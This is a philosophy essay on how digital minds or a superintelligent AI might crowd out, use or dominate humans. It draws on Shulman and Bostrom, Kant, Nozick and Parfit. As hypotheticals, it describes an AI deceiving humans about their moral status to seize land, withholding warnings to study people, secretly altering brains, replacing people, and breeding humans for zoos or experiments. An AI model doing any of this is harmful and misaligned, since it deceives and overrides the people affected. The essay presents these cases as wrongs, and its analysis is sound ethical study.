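Digital minds, which run on computers, could crowd out humans even without having a higher moral status. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish a "super-patient", which has superhuman moral status, as Agar's post-persons do, from a "super-beneficiary", which is far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Nozick had used an extreme super-beneficiary, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

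Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. They might think thousands of times faster than people, so that one calendar year contained thousands of years of experience. They might feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. They might also need very little energy. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life. In a shortage, there would be a strong argument for giving that energy to the digital minds instead.

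Digital minds could also multiply quickly. If a million of them doubled in number every month, there would be about 8.2 billion after thirteen months, roughly the number of humans alive today. An equal basic income for everyone could then fall below what a human needs to buy food. If each mind had one vote, digital minds could soon decide who owned what.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* that this conflates being outweighed by one mind with being outweighed by many. The difference matters for moral status. An Icelander counts for as much as an Indian, although Indians outnumber Icelanders by more than 3,000 to one. Humans could likewise keep full moral status even if they lost every vote.

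On some accounts, equal moral status protects humans even less. Douglas's *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (2012) describes David DeGrazia's "Interests Model", on which all sentient beings have the same status but some have stronger interests. On this model, we should usually save a human before a dog because the human has more to lose. For the same reason, we should save a digital mind before a human if the digital mind had more to lose.

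Shulman and Bostrom think humans and super-beneficiaries could both do very well under a compromise that gave humans 0.01% of resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by agreeing. If the resources included all the galaxies within reach, humans would have about two million. The arrangement would be hard to maintain when humans are weak and outnumbered.

One suggestion is to design digital minds that want to uphold the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about this, because many people would object to genetically engineering children to accept their parents' privileges. If digital minds are persons, humans could wrong them just as an AI could wrong humans.

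### Humans kept for work, for study and on show

In 1785 Kant wrote that people should treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" leaves room for ordinary ways of using other people. A passenger uses a bus driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to the job and can leave it. Kant's own example of wrongful use is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to. The lender can't agree to what is really happening, because the plan works only if he doesn't know about it.

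Kant also distinguished things that have a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from things that have dignity, which can't. Some Caribbean planters literally put a price on people, working them to death because buying new captives was cheaper than keeping them alive.

An AI could employ humans without breaking Kant's rule against treating people merely as means if they knew what they were agreeing to and had a real option to refuse. If the AI owned all the farmland and fed only those who worked for it, people's agreement to work for it would show little about what they wanted.

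In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit describes a gangster who regards other people as mere tools but pays for his coffee because robbing the seller isn't worth the trouble. Parfit says the gangster's attitude is wrong but buying the coffee isn't. An AI that paid humans fairly only while this was cheaper than building robots would be like the gangster. Its workers would have no complaint about their wages, but they would have good reason to worry about how it would treat them once robots became cheaper.

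Studying people can amount to merely using them, even without violence. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men in Alabama with syphilis. It told them it was treating them, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. The men got free meals and burial money. An AI that watched a human settlement from a distance might harm nobody, but if it foresaw a crop failure and kept quiet to see how people coped, it would be doing much the same thing.

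People can also be exhibits. In 1906 the Bronx Zoo displayed Ota Benga, a young man from the Congo, in its monkey house. Black ministers protested, and the zoo ended the exhibit within weeks. Better food and a larger enclosure would not have answered the ministers' objection. Actors who play villagers in an open-air museum are on display too, but they chose the job and go home at night.

An AI that bred humans for a zoo might argue that they would never have existed otherwise. Nozick considers a similar defence from a couple who have a child intending to kill it at three, and who say that three years of life are better than none. He answers that an existing person has claims even against those who created him in order to violate those claims.

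Kant's ban on using people merely as means doesn't directly cover the most discussed danger, which is that an AI would kill people as a side effect. An AI whose waste heat killed everyone would not be using people for anything, but it would still break the other half of Kant's rule because it would not be treating them as ends.

### Would a cleverer mind know this, and would it care?

Some people hope that a superintelligence would be too wise to mistreat anyone. The orthogonality thesis is one reason to doubt this. The hope also combines two claims that philosophers distinguish. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. Motivational internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without some motive to avoid it.

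Someone can accept realism without internalism, or the reverse. A realist who rejects internalism thinks an AI could know that killing people was wrong and not be moved by that knowledge at all. If someone instead accepts internalism but rejects realism, they think an AI that judged killing wrong would be reluctant to kill, but that a fully intelligent AI might never make that judgement. Shulman and Bostrom also treat moral knowledge and motivation as separate when they imagine a digital mind that starts life with both extensive moral knowledge and a perfect motivation to do right.

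For wisdom alone to protect humans, there would have to be moral truths, and the AI would have to discover them. The truths would have to include strong protection for humans, which Agar's argument puts in doubt. And knowing them would have to move the AI strongly enough to change what it did. Someone who gave each of these four steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would get:

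0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Human ethicists provide some evidence about the last step. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and reported in 2014 that about 60% of ethicists considered it morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with only 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a rate not detectably different from that of the other groups. This evidence is limited to a small sample of self-reports from one species, but it does concern how more intelligent creatures treat less intelligent ones.

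Internalists can reply that the ethicists felt some reluctance and ate the meat anyway. The reply works, but it means that the motive internalists attach to moral judgment may be faint. A faint motive, like the slight care Christiano hopes for, would probably help humans only if the AI gave up very little by sparing them.

Agar thinks humans should defer to cleverer beings about moral status, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. He limits this to sincere beings. Mathematicians gain nothing from persuading him about decimals, but a superintelligence that wanted humanity's land would gain from persuading humans that they had a lower moral status, so humans would do well to get a second opinion.

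### Welfare and standing

Futures in which humans survive can be sorted by asking whether people's lives go well and whether the AI treats them as persons. The answers can come apart in both directions:

| | The AI treats people as persons | The AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| **People fare well** | A port town owns the harbour an AI wants. The AI makes an honest offer, the town says no, and the AI builds elsewhere. | An AI keeps a cheerful village because it likes watching it. When somebody grows restless, it adjusts her brain while she sleeps. |
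| **People fare badly** | A community refuses the AI's medicine after the AI has explained the risks. The AI respects this, and many of them die at fifty. | An AI breeds people for painful experiments. |

Doctors already face a conflict between a patient's welfare and her choice when an adult Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. Most will let her die if she understands what she is refusing. They think the decision is hers, even though they don't think her death is good for her. A community's refusal is harder to respect, because it also applies to children who haven't refused anything themselves.

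On welfare alone, the cheerful village ranks far above the community that refuses medicine, and perhaps level with the port town. Ranking the communities by standing as well shows what is wrong in the village. Nozick asked whether it would be all right to breed natural slaves who were content with their lot, and the villagers are close to being such slaves.

The difference is clearest when the AI can replace people. Suppose it painlessly kills one villager in the night and puts an equally happy one in her bed, with matching memories, so that nobody notices. The woman it killed has lost the rest of her life, and if the AI is a moral agent, it has wronged her. Yet total welfare is unchanged, so if only the total mattered, there would be nothing to object to.

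A hedonist might say that standing matters only because people who lack it usually suffer, so a village where nobody suffers has lost nothing. This view is consistent, but it implies that the brain adjustments are acceptable too. On an objective-list view, running one's own life may be among the things that make it go well, so the question of standing overlaps with the question of welfare. They are still different questions, because the community that refuses medicine runs its own life and does badly by almost any measure of welfare.

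Treating people as persons comes in degrees too. An AI might ask permission before entering anyone's house but never consult them about changes to the climate. It might also treat everyone perfectly well and still dominate them in Pettit's sense, by having unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
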